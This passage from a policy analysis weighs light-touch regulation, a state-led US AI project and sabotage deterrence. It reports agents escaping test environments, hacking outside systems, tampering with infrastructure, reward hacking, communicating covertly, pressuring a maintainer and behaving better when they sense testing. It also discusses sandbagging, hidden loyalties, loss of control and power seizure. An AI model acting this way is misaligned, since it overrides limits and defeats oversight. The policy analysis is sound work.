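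The EU can keep a model off the market, so its law is not light-touch. It is uncertain how much the law will restrain companies. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had left their test environments. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026) reports that some lawyers think the law's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the EU's strictest powers would not apply to testing, the stage at which many of this year's incidents happened.

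In China, private companies such as Moonshot and DeepSeek develop their own models, but the state plays an active role. The Interim Measures for generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, required security assessments for services able to influence public opinion and made providers responsible for the content their models generate. The government's AI Plus plan of August 2025 aims for more than 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027. Moonshot publishes its models' weights. The state therefore controls the content models generate for the Chinese public more tightly than it controls the spread of their capabilities abroad.

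The accord is the weakest of these arrangements on paper, although Trump calls it "morally binding". Stan points out that it sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. Each company also hires its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to avoid upsetting the client. Barnett and Scher list other ways a company could make an evaluation useless, such as giving outside testers a weaker version of its model or making little effort to bring out the dangerous abilities being tested for. An auditor would need enough access to rule these out.

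The government's own testers might supply a second opinion, but their independence is in doubt too. Officials at the Commerce Department's nominally independent AI centre had to start reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

The list of signatories also has a gap, because it includes Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX but not Amazon or Moonshot, which both publish open-weight models.

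### Loss of control

The incidents of 2026 test the claim that companies can find faults and correct them in time. In July, according to Reuters' *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing* (2026), an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI published its findings in August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), alongside a separate investigation by METR, which evaluates AI systems. OpenAI's account covers tampering with infrastructure, unauthorised communication through a message board that came back after being wiped, and reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what its developers wanted.

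OpenAI disclosed a serious fault, let outsiders investigate and changed its security, which is roughly how rapid correction should work. Despite these changes, Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that the company's agents escaped again in September, about two months after the first break-in, and that it stopped training once more.

Other companies had similar trouble. According to Mascellino, by the end of September Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta had disclosed an incident of its own. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the first case before the White House's new AI task force, in October, concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

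One test suggests why these faults are hard to remove. In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cyber task with internet access and with its cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. When the institute reran the scenario for *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, even though it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less but said more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may disappear outside tests.

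These incidents show that developers cannot reliably predict what their agents will do or keep them inside a test environment. They do not show that models are about to escape permanently, and several happened because a company had deliberately given a model a hacking task. People noticed the incidents and have so far been able to stop the systems involved because the agents could not prevent it.

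Light-touch regulation also depends on executives taking safety warnings seriously. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. A law that protects whistleblowers helps an employee take such a warning elsewhere, but it does not oblige anyone to act on it.

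However, companies have given up revenue for safety. OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short in alignment tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Anthropic later delayed training its next model. These decisions are evidence that voluntary restraint can work, but the sacrifices were fairly small. OpenAI had GPT-6.2 Astra on the market in November. Nobody yet knows whether a company would accept a year's delay while its competitors carried on.

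Barnett and Scher give a high rating mainly because they think nobody knows how to align superintelligence. The incidents cannot show whether that view is correct, but they do weaken the claim that companies would fix each problem before the next, more capable model arrived.

### Misuse

Once developers publish a model's weights, safeguards are easy to remove, so the time open-weight models lag behind the frontier is a rough measure of how long society has to prepare. This lag is about three months on general benchmarks and six to seven months in cybersecurity.

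The UK AI Security Institute's tests show the kind of cyberattacks that AI may make possible. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over the institute's small, weakly defended practice network. By December, two OpenAI models had compromised the institute's hardest network in every run they completed, according to *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never compromised that network. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

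The conditions favoured the attackers because nobody was defending the network, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. Even so, with a lag of six to seven months, open-weight models would have a similar ability by about mid-2027. Anyone could then run them without a company watching for misuse.

Defenders can use the months before open-weight models catch up to prepare, provided the companies give them early access. A browser maker that needs two months to find and fix the flaws that a new model can exploit finishes in time, but a hospital that needs eighteen months to replace its old equipment is exposed for about a year. Defensive acceleration is therefore most convincing for software that updates quickly, and least convincing for old industrial and medical systems and for biology, where a new vaccine has to physically reach people.

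Open-weight developers can also choose to remove dangerous abilities. Moonshot took cyberattack material out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The model's predecessor had scored 33%, so most of the new ability still became public.

None of the American requirements in the table stops a developer from publishing model weights. But the leading open-weight models are Chinese, and a stricter American law would not stop their developers from releasing them. Some of the misuse risk that Barnett and Scher attribute to light-touch regulation would remain under a state-led project in the United States, unless that project could also slow Chinese companies.

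Theft and copying could shorten the lag further. Barnett and Scher expect foreign governments to steal model weights unless the US government helps companies with security or requires them to improve it, both of which their version of light-touch regulation allows. Copying by distillation is easier because it needs no break-in. If the lag grows during 2027, after the American moves against distillation and against smuggled and rented chips, that would suggest Chinese developers had relied heavily on those sources. If it stays at three months, a light-touch government has fewer ways to slow the spread than it hoped.

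### War and lock-in

Barnett and Scher's main argument for a lower risk of war is that private companies alarm China less than an American military project would. If the United States does not seem to be racing for dominance, China has less reason to race or to sabotage American companies.

That advantage depends on how Chinese officials see the arrangement. Basu reports that Trump increasingly treats American AI dominance as central to his legacy, and the director of national intelligence chairs the White House task force. Chinese officials might reasonably conclude that the companies are part of a national effort, whatever their status under American law. The talks between Trump and President Xi in November suggest that both governments still think agreement is possible.

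Accidents are a danger more specific to this strategy. Nextgov's *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents obtained data from two American government agencies and tried to hack the Education Department's website. Suppose an agent broke into a Chinese military network in the same way. Chinese officials would have to decide quickly whether it was a company's mistake or an American attack, and the White House might not know either. California gives companies 15 days to report an incident and New York will give them 72 hours, but both are far too long in a military crisis. The task force plans a faster system for reporting breaches and hacks. This would be useful under any strategy, but most of all under light-touch regulation, because government officials are not present at the companies when something goes wrong.

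Lock-in looks less likely when many companies have similar capabilities. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, whose argument Barnett and Scher discuss, think private development would spread power more evenly than a single national project. Current competition supports their view, since no company has a large enough lead to dictate terms to the rest of the world.

The short lag makes misuse more likely, but it also makes lock-in less likely. A government that closed the gap in security would probably reduce the risk of misuse and increase the risk of lock-in.

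Barnett and Scher are unsure that competition will protect anyone for long. They expect AI to cause great economic inequality even with several developers, and say that somebody seeking power could still use extortion. A company whose AI greatly speeds up its research might also pull ahead within a few months, before any rule in the table required it to tell the public. Their middling rating seems fair, since the present balance is encouraging but nothing in the strategy preserves it.

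### Whether it can last

Barnett and Scher call light-touch regulation untenable. They argue that AI will become important to armies and economies, and that governments do not leave such technologies to private companies, so the strategy will turn into something else. They find it hard to imagine governments staying out once AI affects national security.

AI already affects national security. A model that can take over a well-protected network for $168 is of obvious interest to an intelligence agency. The American government has also become more involved. A defence undersecretary on its task force is building the system for reporting incidents, and in October the task force warned companies that it would not tolerate late notification. The Pentagon has labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over military uses of Claude, and export controls limit who can buy American chips.

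Yet the government has not taken over decisions about which models to train or release. Stan reports that the task force discussed no new laws at its first official meeting. In *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, Robles (2026) reports that Vice President Vance praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. After AI agents hacked outside organisations over the summer, the White House responded with a voluntary accord.

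Part of the disagreement is about when light-touch regulation ends. Barnett and Scher describe it as allowing companies to operate much like defence contractors, which sell to the military and meet its security requirements but run their own affairs. For decades, governments have relied on private companies to build fighter aircraft. Governments could therefore become more involved in AI without abandoning light-touch regulation, as long as officials do not direct development.

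The events of 2026 support the prediction that governments will get more involved, but count against the idea that the first militarily useful models would bring a rapid government takeover. Five months is a short test, and a single attack that killed many people could change policy within days. The accord mentions possible future laws, and the task force's 120 days for deciding how the government should handle AI end in mid-February 2027.

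Light-touch regulation is likely to end, so it needs a good way of ending, and Barnett and Scher describe three. The United States could use its companies' lead to impose control on other countries, defensive technology could become good enough to make dangerous AI elsewhere tolerable, or governments could reach an agreement and verify it. All three depend on alignment being fairly easy, because development continues throughout. If alignment is hard, their approach relies on companies noticing in time and pressing for a halt. A government that waits for a disaster before choosing would have to decide in a hurry, probably with less trust between rivals than there is now.

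### Signs that it is failing

Supporters and critics could agree in advance on what would change their minds. These signs would count against light-touch regulation:

- An agent escapes again through a weakness that its developer said it had fixed, or keeps operating after people try to shut it down.
- Victims or foreign governments discover serious incidents before the responsible company reports them.
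- The six companies hire auditors by the deadline, but no audit has finished by the end of 2027, or a company releases a model over its auditor's objections.
- A major developer weakens its safeguards and gives a competitor's behaviour as the reason.
- Open-weight models can take over well-defended networks while hospitals and power companies are still fixing the flaws that closed models found.
- One company's lead grows from weeks to a year or more, and neither its board nor any government can find out what its unreleased models can do.

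If officials began deciding which models a company may train, light-touch regulation would have ended. People would still have to judge whether its replacement was safer.

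## Assessing a state-led project

A state-led project, in which the government directs frontier AI development, has official backers in the United States. In 2024, a congressional commission on China recommended that Congress fund a race to AGI through a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Gibbons notes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026) that Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025.

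Barnett and Scher rate a national project low-risk for misuse but high-risk for loss of control, war and lock-in. None of the other strategies they assess gets three high ratings. Supporters of a national project answer that somebody will be the first to control superintelligence, and that an elected government would be safer than the Chinese Communist Party.

### Degrees of state control

A government can take control of AI gradually. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) examines what a full project would need. It draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists, from AI researchers to former special forces operators, conducted for Gladstone AI, an American company that studies AI and national security. Harris and Harris want heavy state involvement, but most of the energy, defence and security specialists they asked doubted the government could run frontier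 development day to day.

They therefore propose a partnership in which companies would build the models. The government, probably through the Department of Energy, would supervise them and monitor security, the control of AI systems and the chain of command.

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, describes a legal route to restricting frontier training through the Defense Production Act, which lets the president compel companies to accept contracts needed for national defence and direct the distribution of the supplies and services involved. The government could use these powers to reserve enough compute to in effect ban frontier training everywhere else, without buying an AI company. Whether a president could go that far without Congress or the courts is an open legal question.

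| Version | What the state does | What companies still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Support | Helps with security, limits chip exports, funds infrastructure | Which models to train and release |
| National champion | Favours one developer | Most things, but at one company |
| Partnership | Sets the aims; oversees security, AI control and the chain of command | Engineering and hiring |
| Compelled contracts | Directs the companies' work and reserves compute | Little about frontier training, though they keep their owners |
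| Nationalisation | Owns and runs the project | Nothing |

Barnett and Scher rate a project that races for dominance. They think a softer version, such as a partnership set up to protect an American lead, could later turn into such a race. But a government can help companies protect their model weights, and stay ahead of China in technology generally, without racing to superintelligence.

### From pooled compute to dominance

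The best-known case for racing is *Situational Awareness*, which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. He thought superintelligence might arrive before the end of the decade. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes his prediction that countries that have it would hold "complete dominance over those who don't".

Such a project would begin by pooling companies' compute and staff. With the combined chips, it could train a larger model than any one company could alone. But *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a note from the research group Forethought, points out that a single project would probably be more bureaucratic and try fewer ideas. China might also respond by pooling its own developers.

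Cost limits how much of a state-led project a government could carry out by itself. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each cost about half a percent of American GDP in their peak years, according to Barnett and Scher. In a $30 trillion economy, that would be $150 billion a year, half of the roughly $300 billion that the largest cloud companies expected to spend on infrastructure in 2025. Harris and Harris propose giving private investors a share of the profits from any model the project could safely sell, so that they keep funding more capable models. Taxpayers would fund security, oversight and research on controlling AI, which investors have little reason to support.

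The project would then have to secure its weights and algorithms. Harris and Harris insist that it do this before speeding up research, because faster research at a leaky laboratory also speeds up China's progress. One researcher told them that people at work joked that their laboratory was "the leading Chinese AI lab". American agencies cannot lawfully spy on American companies, so Chinese intelligence may sometimes know more about a laboratory's progress than the White House does.

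Good security would be slow and costly to build. Data centres depend on Chinese-made components, and Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips. Many researchers at American laboratories are Chinese nationals, and the Chinese government is known to exploit people's family ties to the mainland. Excluding those researchers might prevent some leaks, but the project would also lose people it needs.

The next step is to widen the lead, mainly through export controls. Harris and Harris also propose that American agencies disrupt Chinese projects, which would add the dangers of sabotage. The project's leaders would need to know the size of their lead, which is hard to measure from outside. Barnett and Scher note that a developer can make a model underperform on tests or hide its abilities behind a password.

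Once it had a lead, the project would use AI systems to do AI research. Thousands of copies of a model could run experiments and help design a better model, whose copies would then do the same. If each generation sped up the next by enough, progress could become extremely fast, which people in the field call an intelligence explosion. Progress could also stall if the difficulty of finding better ideas grew faster than the models' ability to find them.

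Finally, the project would have to turn better AI into a decisive strategic advantage. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that analysts worry most about AI that could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or design an impenetrable missile defence. Barnett and Scher think it may be much safer to aim for one specific capability than to build superintelligence and then work out how to use it. They also ask whether a demonstration and a believable promise to share the benefits could win rivals over without violence.

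Barnett and Scher list seven ways the plan could fail. The lead may be too small, dangerous capabilities may spread, a war may start, or AI may stop improving. The AI may be misaligned, it may not yield a decisive advantage, or the people in charge may abuse their power or be unable to use it. If the project had an 80% chance of getting past each obstacle, given that it had got past the earlier ones, it would succeed about 21% of the time (0.8^7). At 90% each, the figure would be about 48%. These percentages are invented. The failures also differ greatly in severity, since misaligned AI could destroy the country, while a halt in AI progress would mean it had wasted a lot of money.

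### How long a lead could last

Nvidia makes an estimated 25 times as much compute as Huawei, yet the best Chinese open-weight model is only about three months behind the best closed models. Suppose better algorithms cut the compute needed to train an equally good model to a third each year. If compute were all that mattered, a developer with a twenty-fifth as much would be about three years behind, because three years of such progress would cut the requirement 27-fold. Chinese developers must be making up most of that time in other ways. Good engineering surely explains some of it, and published research, smuggled or rented chips, and distillation presumably explain the rest.

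Small leaks matter because just 4% of Nvidia's chips, if supplied to Chinese developers by smugglers and foreign data centres, would match everything Huawei makes. The size of the trade is uncertain, but Nvidia no longer dismisses it. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing on 3 December that he now believes people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

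Export controls also give China a reason to improve its own chips. DeepSeek said in December that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for one of its models, as TechNode reported in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Running a model is easier than training one, but automated research would also need huge amounts of compute to run models.

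Automated research might make the compute gap matter more. If AI systems do the research, a country with 25 times the compute can run roughly 25 times as many AI researchers. Stolen weights would give China the same researchers, but fewer chips to run them on. An American project that started now could therefore count on a lead of months. It might get a year or two if it first stopped most of the smuggling, copying and theft, but that would require secure data centres, which take years to build.

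### Loss of control

A single project could slow down without losing customers to a domestic competitor, and its leaders could impose a safeguard on all American frontier development with one order. Barnett and Scher, who oppose the strategy, accept that a halt would be simpler to arrange with fewer developers. A long lead would help most, because a project two years ahead could spend one year learning to control its systems and still finish first.

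Politics could make that pause difficult. Forethought thinks a project created to beat China would struggle to stop at the crucial moment, even with a larger lead than private companies would have had. China might also speed up in response to the project.

Katzke and Futerman also argue that only a very sudden jump in AI capability is likely to produce a decisive advantage, because rivals can copy or disrupt gradual progress before anyone gets far ahead. A sudden jump also leaves researchers the least time to find out whether their methods of control still work, and a system able to defeat the world's armies would be the worst one to lose control of. If AI can provide the decisive advantage that motivates the race, loss of control is therefore both more likely and more harmful.

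Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the United States should centralise development, but proposes seven features that would make a centralised project safer. One is a system for passing bad news upwards. Technical staff would report at regular intervals, and also whenever effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) grew by a set factor or a model showed a listed dangerous ability. For comparison, OpenAI's safety framework at the time called for new tests at every twofold increase in effective compute, Anthropic's at every fourfold and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold.

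Urgent warnings would go through something like CRITIC, an American system for sending critical intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut delivery time to the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Staff who thought the project was being reckless could complain through a dissent channel, which would have to resolve the complaint. Someone else would speak for them to keep them anonymous.

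Most of the other features concern who can stop the work. Both leaders and technical staff could call an emergency pause, and nobody could begin a new stage without first making a case that it was safe. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, would decide whether to approve new models. Auditors and a separate risk team would check the project and estimate the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint. A geopolitics division would prepare for events such as theft of the weights or a power grab inside the project. Another team would develop ways to verify an international agreement. A research plan would limit how far AI systems could speed up their own development.

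These are better safeguards than any American company now has to accept. The reporting system would make it harder for executives to ignore their own researchers. The board is the part most likely to fail. Its members might have to tell a president that the project must stop for six months when intelligence officials think China is three months behind. Congress can give them the legal power to do that but cannot make them willing to use it, and a president determined to continue would look for a way around them.

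Barnett and Scher give the project the same high risk rating as light-touch regulation, which seems right for a project with a lead of a few months. A project with a secure two-year lead and a board that leaders obeyed would probably be safer than several companies racing each other. Harris and Harris, who want the United States to win, concede that a project very close to superintelligence might make things worse by continuing without reliable means of control.

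### Misuse and theft

A state-led project would reduce misuse mainly by keeping powerful models away from people who would abuse them. It would not publish its weights, and it could use the government's best security at a small number of sites. With fewer security systems to maintain, staff would have fewer chances to leave one badly protected.

A large state-led project can lose part of this advantage. Forethought distinguishes weaknesses that grow with the number of projects, such as separate security systems, from those that grow with the total number of people and buildings. A crash programme to beat China might employ more people than all the private projects it replaced, and any of them could leak secrets, take a bribe or give in to a threat.

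A single project's weights would be more valuable than any one company's, so foreign governments would try harder and sooner to steal them. Forethought therefore expects centralisation to help more against terrorists than against China. A criminal group that could have stolen weights from a careless startup may have no chance against a government site, while Chinese intelligence has the skill and a stronger motive to keep trying.

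A government could get some of the same protection by requiring several private laboratories to have high security and helping them achieve it. American developers could still publish weights unless another rule stopped them. In rating the risk of misuse as low, Barnett and Scher also assume that the United States holds back AI development abroad, including at companies like Moonshot. Holding back foreign development is the part of the plan most likely to start a war.

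### War and the Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman try to show that the case for racing is self-defeating. They grant its two main assumptions, that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. On these assumptions, the United States has a strong reason to build it before China does.

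But Chinese leaders would reason the same way and see an American project as a threat to China's survival, because a country that could disable their nuclear weapons could dictate terms to them permanently. If Chinese spies can steal the research, China keeps pace and the United States gains little. If they cannot, China has a reason to attack before the project is finished, and its leaders might consider a cyberattack or a limited strike on data centres less dangerous than waiting.

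Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons China might not try to stop a US project. First, China might not realise what superintelligence means, but then it would not be racing and the United States would have no need to. Second, the United States might hide the project. Everyone Harris and Harris asked thought its electricity use would reveal it, and specialists told them that splitting it between distant sites would leave the links between the sites too exposed. Third, China might think it could win the race, but that would require a race so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

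Rendall and colleagues also oppose racing, but give reasons to doubt that China would attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until very late. They might not be able to destroy a rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power bombing another over computers that seem to be doing no harm. An attack would be easier to imagine if an intelligence explosion were plainly under way. In the Cuban missile crisis, the United States risked nuclear war over a smaller change in the balance of power than superintelligence might bring. Taiwan, which makes many of the chips, is already a place where China and the United States could fight.

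A government can also believe in superintelligence enough to race for it but not enough to go to war over it. Chinese leaders who saw a 20% chance that an American project would produce a decisive advantage might spend heavily on their own project, because the consequences of being wrong are so serious. They would need much more confidence to bomb the American project. A race therefore need not lead to war, though the danger would grow as the project approached success and doubts faded.

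If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would survive superintelligence, states would have much less reason to attack. They would also have much less reason to race, so his view gives little support to the case for a national project.

Harris and Harris make the strongest reply. They think private American companies approaching superintelligence would provoke China too, so the United States would face the danger without a national project to manage it. They also distrust a negotiated alternative, pointing out that Russia secretly broke the treaty banning medium-range missiles and that China is expanding its nuclear forces while refusing to discuss them.

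Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example in which a government would still race. American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they hold back. They consider the two outcomes equally bad, so building looks like the smaller risk. However, the calculation leaves out war. If starting the project added more than ten percentage points to the risk of a catastrophic war, holding back would be better. Holding back would also be better if a verifiable agreement reduced the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10%.

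The assessment of a state-led project therefore depends heavily on whether China is already racing. Harris and Harris thought it was in April 2025, citing a Chinese plan to invest a trillion yuan in AI infrastructure, which they valued at about $275 billion after adjusting for lower Chinese prices. Rendall and colleagues, writing eighteen months later, think China does not yet appear set on a race to superintelligence. The behaviour of Chinese companies fits the later view better, since a government seeking a decisive advantage would be unlikely to let Moonshot publish the weights of its best models. However, an American crash programme could change Chinese policy quickly.

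### How a few people could seize power

Anyone who could use superintelligence to dominate other countries could probably also use it to dominate their own. Katzke and Futerman think this makes a coup in the United States far more likely, and that a project meant to defend liberal democracy could end it.

People who seize power have always needed soldiers to follow their orders and officials to keep the country running, so a plot can fail if enough of them refuse. AI systems that did this work would remove that obstacle unless their developers built them to refuse illegal orders. Harris and Harris warn that automation could leave a laboratory's most advanced research in the hands of a few people, or even one. An official appointed for four years might end up with more power than any leader in history.

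Forethought gives several reasons why a single project risks concentrating power more than many projects would. Its leaders could keep the most capable systems to themselves, because no competitor would be selling something similar. Someone could secretly train the systems to be loyal to one person, and fewer outside experts would be able to detect it. The project would also be close to the president, merging two centres of power that might otherwise have checked each other. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that, if an intelligence explosion were large enough, the first project could become a de facto world government.

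Harris and Harris share the fear but argue that an American project could at least have public oversight, while superintelligence controlled by the Chinese Communist Party would belong to Xi Jinping. Their comparison is fair if those are the only two possibilities. Forethought compares a single American project with several, and tentatively concludes that centralisation is harmful on balance because it concentrates power.

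Harris and Harris would borrow some safeguards from the control of nuclear weapons. Several people would have to approve major decisions independently, and the project would check instructions before its most dangerous models could act on them. No one would work alone with a highly persuasive model. Overseers would talk directly to researchers, because some companies now filter what the government hears.

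Forethought suggests letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, so that the public also has access to powerful AI. The rules could also bar the project from political lobbying or buying media companies. All these measures could fail if the people they restrain become strong enough to ignore them, though rival companies are harder to abolish than rules.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that a company separate from the government can seek limits on how the military uses its AI. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that the government refused to accept any restrictions. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

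Courts have disagreed about whether the government could lawfully designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. In August 2026, a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September, an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation under a different law by two votes to one, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. The majority accepted that the company's ability to influence its models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

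The government's worry is reasonable. A company that can alter a model the army relies on could build in a secret loyalty to itself, and nobody elected its executives. But because Anthropic is independent, it could refuse the government's terms and argue its case in public. In a nationalised project, an employee would have to raise the same objection, and the project could quickly replace them.

### What the Manhattan Project can teach

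Supporters cite the Manhattan Project for its speed, secrecy and success, but Soviet spies inside it, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, passed on the bomb's design. The Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949, four years after the first American test. An AI project would have to protect files that a thief could copy in full, and the lead it would be protecting is currently much shorter than four years.

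Those four years also show that a lead does not automatically bring dominance. Although the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, it could not stop the Soviet Union from building its own or from tightening its hold on Eastern Europe. Supporters of an AI project can reply that superintelligence would be useful for far more than destroying cities. That may be true, but the bomb is then a poor guide to what a lead in AI would bring.

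Gibbons argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy, though she finds one part of the comparison useful. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can likewise decide to release a model that might harm millions of people, although the harm would come later, through whoever misuses the model. Nationalising the companies would not solve the problem she describes if it moved those decisions from a few executives to one president. Some other nuclear powers require more than one person to agree to a launch, and an AI project could adopt a similar rule.

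The Manhattan Project shows that a state-led project can continue after the main reason for starting it is gone. It began largely because scientists feared that Nazi Germany would get the bomb first. In late 1944, Allied investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was not close to building one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but almost everyone else stayed.

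## Assessing threats of sabotage

A government that fears a rival's superintelligence can threaten to sabotage the rival's project instead of building its own first, and expect the rival to make the same threat in return. Barnett and Scher rate the risk in a world of such threats as low for misuse, moderate for loss of control and lock-in, and high for war. They are also very unsure whether such a world would be stable.

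### How the threat would work

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) presents the argument for mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which the threat of sabotage deters governments from trying to build superintelligence. In its scenario, a government sees a rival nearing superintelligence. If the rival keeps control of its AI, it may be able to dominate everyone else, and if it loses control, the AI may threaten everyone else. Both outcomes endanger the government's survival, so it would rather disrupt the project than let it finish. The rival can foresee this, so it never makes the attempt.

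Promises would not solve the problem. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia.

The threatened actions escalate from covert interference with a project to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally hostilities unrelated to AI. Starting with the mildest actions gives the rival a chance to back down and shows how seriously the other side takes the matter.

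Hendrycks and colleagues offer MAIM both as a prediction and as advice. In 2025 they thought it already described the position of the leading AI powers, because large AI projects are easy to damage. They advise making that position safer with agreed limits, inspections and regular talks about what each side would not tolerate.

The plan also needs nonproliferation because the threat of sabotage does not deter terrorists, who have no large AI project to lose. Under its competitiveness part, a country uses AI to strengthen its economy and armed forces so that it does not become weak while it holds back from superintelligence. This aim partly conflicts with the threat of sabotage. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, summarises the aim as making sure that others do not reach superintelligence first, which a rival might find hard to distinguish from racing.

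### When the threat holds

For a threat of sabotage to deter a rival, each side must be able to see the other's projects, both must understand which activities would bring an attack, the attack must work, and there must be time to carry it out. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) adds conditions from the general theory of deterrence. The government making the threat must be willing to act on it, the expected loss must outweigh what the rival hopes to gain, and the prospect of loss must influence the rival's leaders.

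Outside observers can easily see buildings but have a poor view of what happens inside them, and whether a project is tolerable may depend on how its staff use a model they already have. MIRI adds that even developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and that its abilities can grow considerably after its main training.

Hendrycks proposes fully automated AI research, or an "intelligence recursion", as the red line. A company could approach that line gradually by handing a little more of the work to AI each month, so that no single month's change would justify an attack. Rendall and colleagues think the current use of coding agents in AI engineering may already be an early stage of this process.

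In a hypothetical example of how long sabotage could take, spies need four weeks to notice that a rival has crossed the red line, leaders need three weeks to believe them and decide, and effective disruption takes another six weeks.

| | Slow final push | Fast final push |
|---|---|---|
| From red line to superintelligence | 39 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Detection, decision and disruption | 13 weeks | 13 weeks |
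| Time to spare | 26 weeks | None; 7 weeks too late |

If only the speed differs and everything else about the two countries stays the same, the government has time at the slower speed to try something mild, see it fail and try something stronger, but at the faster speed the rival has superintelligence while the government's leaders are still arguing about the intelligence reports.

MIRI finds it plausible that the step from recursion to superintelligence takes days to weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years. If they are right, the threat of sabotage can work, but a government cannot check this before the first recursion happens.

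One remedy is to draw the line earlier. MIRI suggests drawing it where someone makes advanced chips or gathers many chips in one place. If the line in the fast case came a year sooner, the government would have 58 weeks instead of six. But an early line also forbids much harmless and useful AI, and the largest existing data centres may already have crossed it.

**Disruption** also has to do more than delay a project. MIRI expects sabotage only to slow development, since developers can go back to a saved copy of a model and replace broken equipment. If a project needs nine months of work and a rival sets it back two months with an attack every four months, it still finishes after 15 months. The six-month delay may be valuable to the rival, but it doesn't prevent the project from finishing. Barnett and Scher also wonder whether repeated sabotage is possible, because each attack uses up a method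 as the victim learns to defend against it.

### The security paradox

Barnett and Scher write that, for threats of sabotage to work, AI projects must be secure enough that terrorists and criminals cannot steal dangerous models, yet open enough that rival states can watch and disrupt them. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, notes that people who want MAIM to work should therefore not want projects to reach the highest level of security, which is meant to withstand the best state hackers. People who would rather see the United States race should want data centres hardened at once.

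The arrangement depends on the best governments being better at hacking than the best criminals. AI is narrowing that gap by making skilled hacking cheap. If criminals can buy something close to a state's hacking ability, no level of security will keep them out of a project while leaving it open to foreign governments.

A foreign agency with enough access to sabotage a training system can often steal the model too, and may prefer to copy it secretly. Some theft between the leading powers might even reduce tensions, because neither could get far ahead. But a second government, and perhaps a third, would then have to keep the stolen copy safe.

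Better defences would not solve the problem either. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, favour deterrence over racing, but they warn that AI-driven surveillance could make covert sabotage infeasible. If projects could also resist cyberattacks, states would have no milder option than threatening missile strikes, which they consider dangerously unstable.

Governments could guard a project's networks as closely as possible while leaving its buildings exposed to attack and open to inspectors. *AI 2040* relies on agreed monitoring and deliberate exposure of this sort. Delaney suggests putting data centres in remote places, away from cities and military sites, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Combining strong network security with exposed buildings protects the weights better than weak security does, and it leaves a physical attack on another country's territory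 as the remaining threat.

### The objections and the replies

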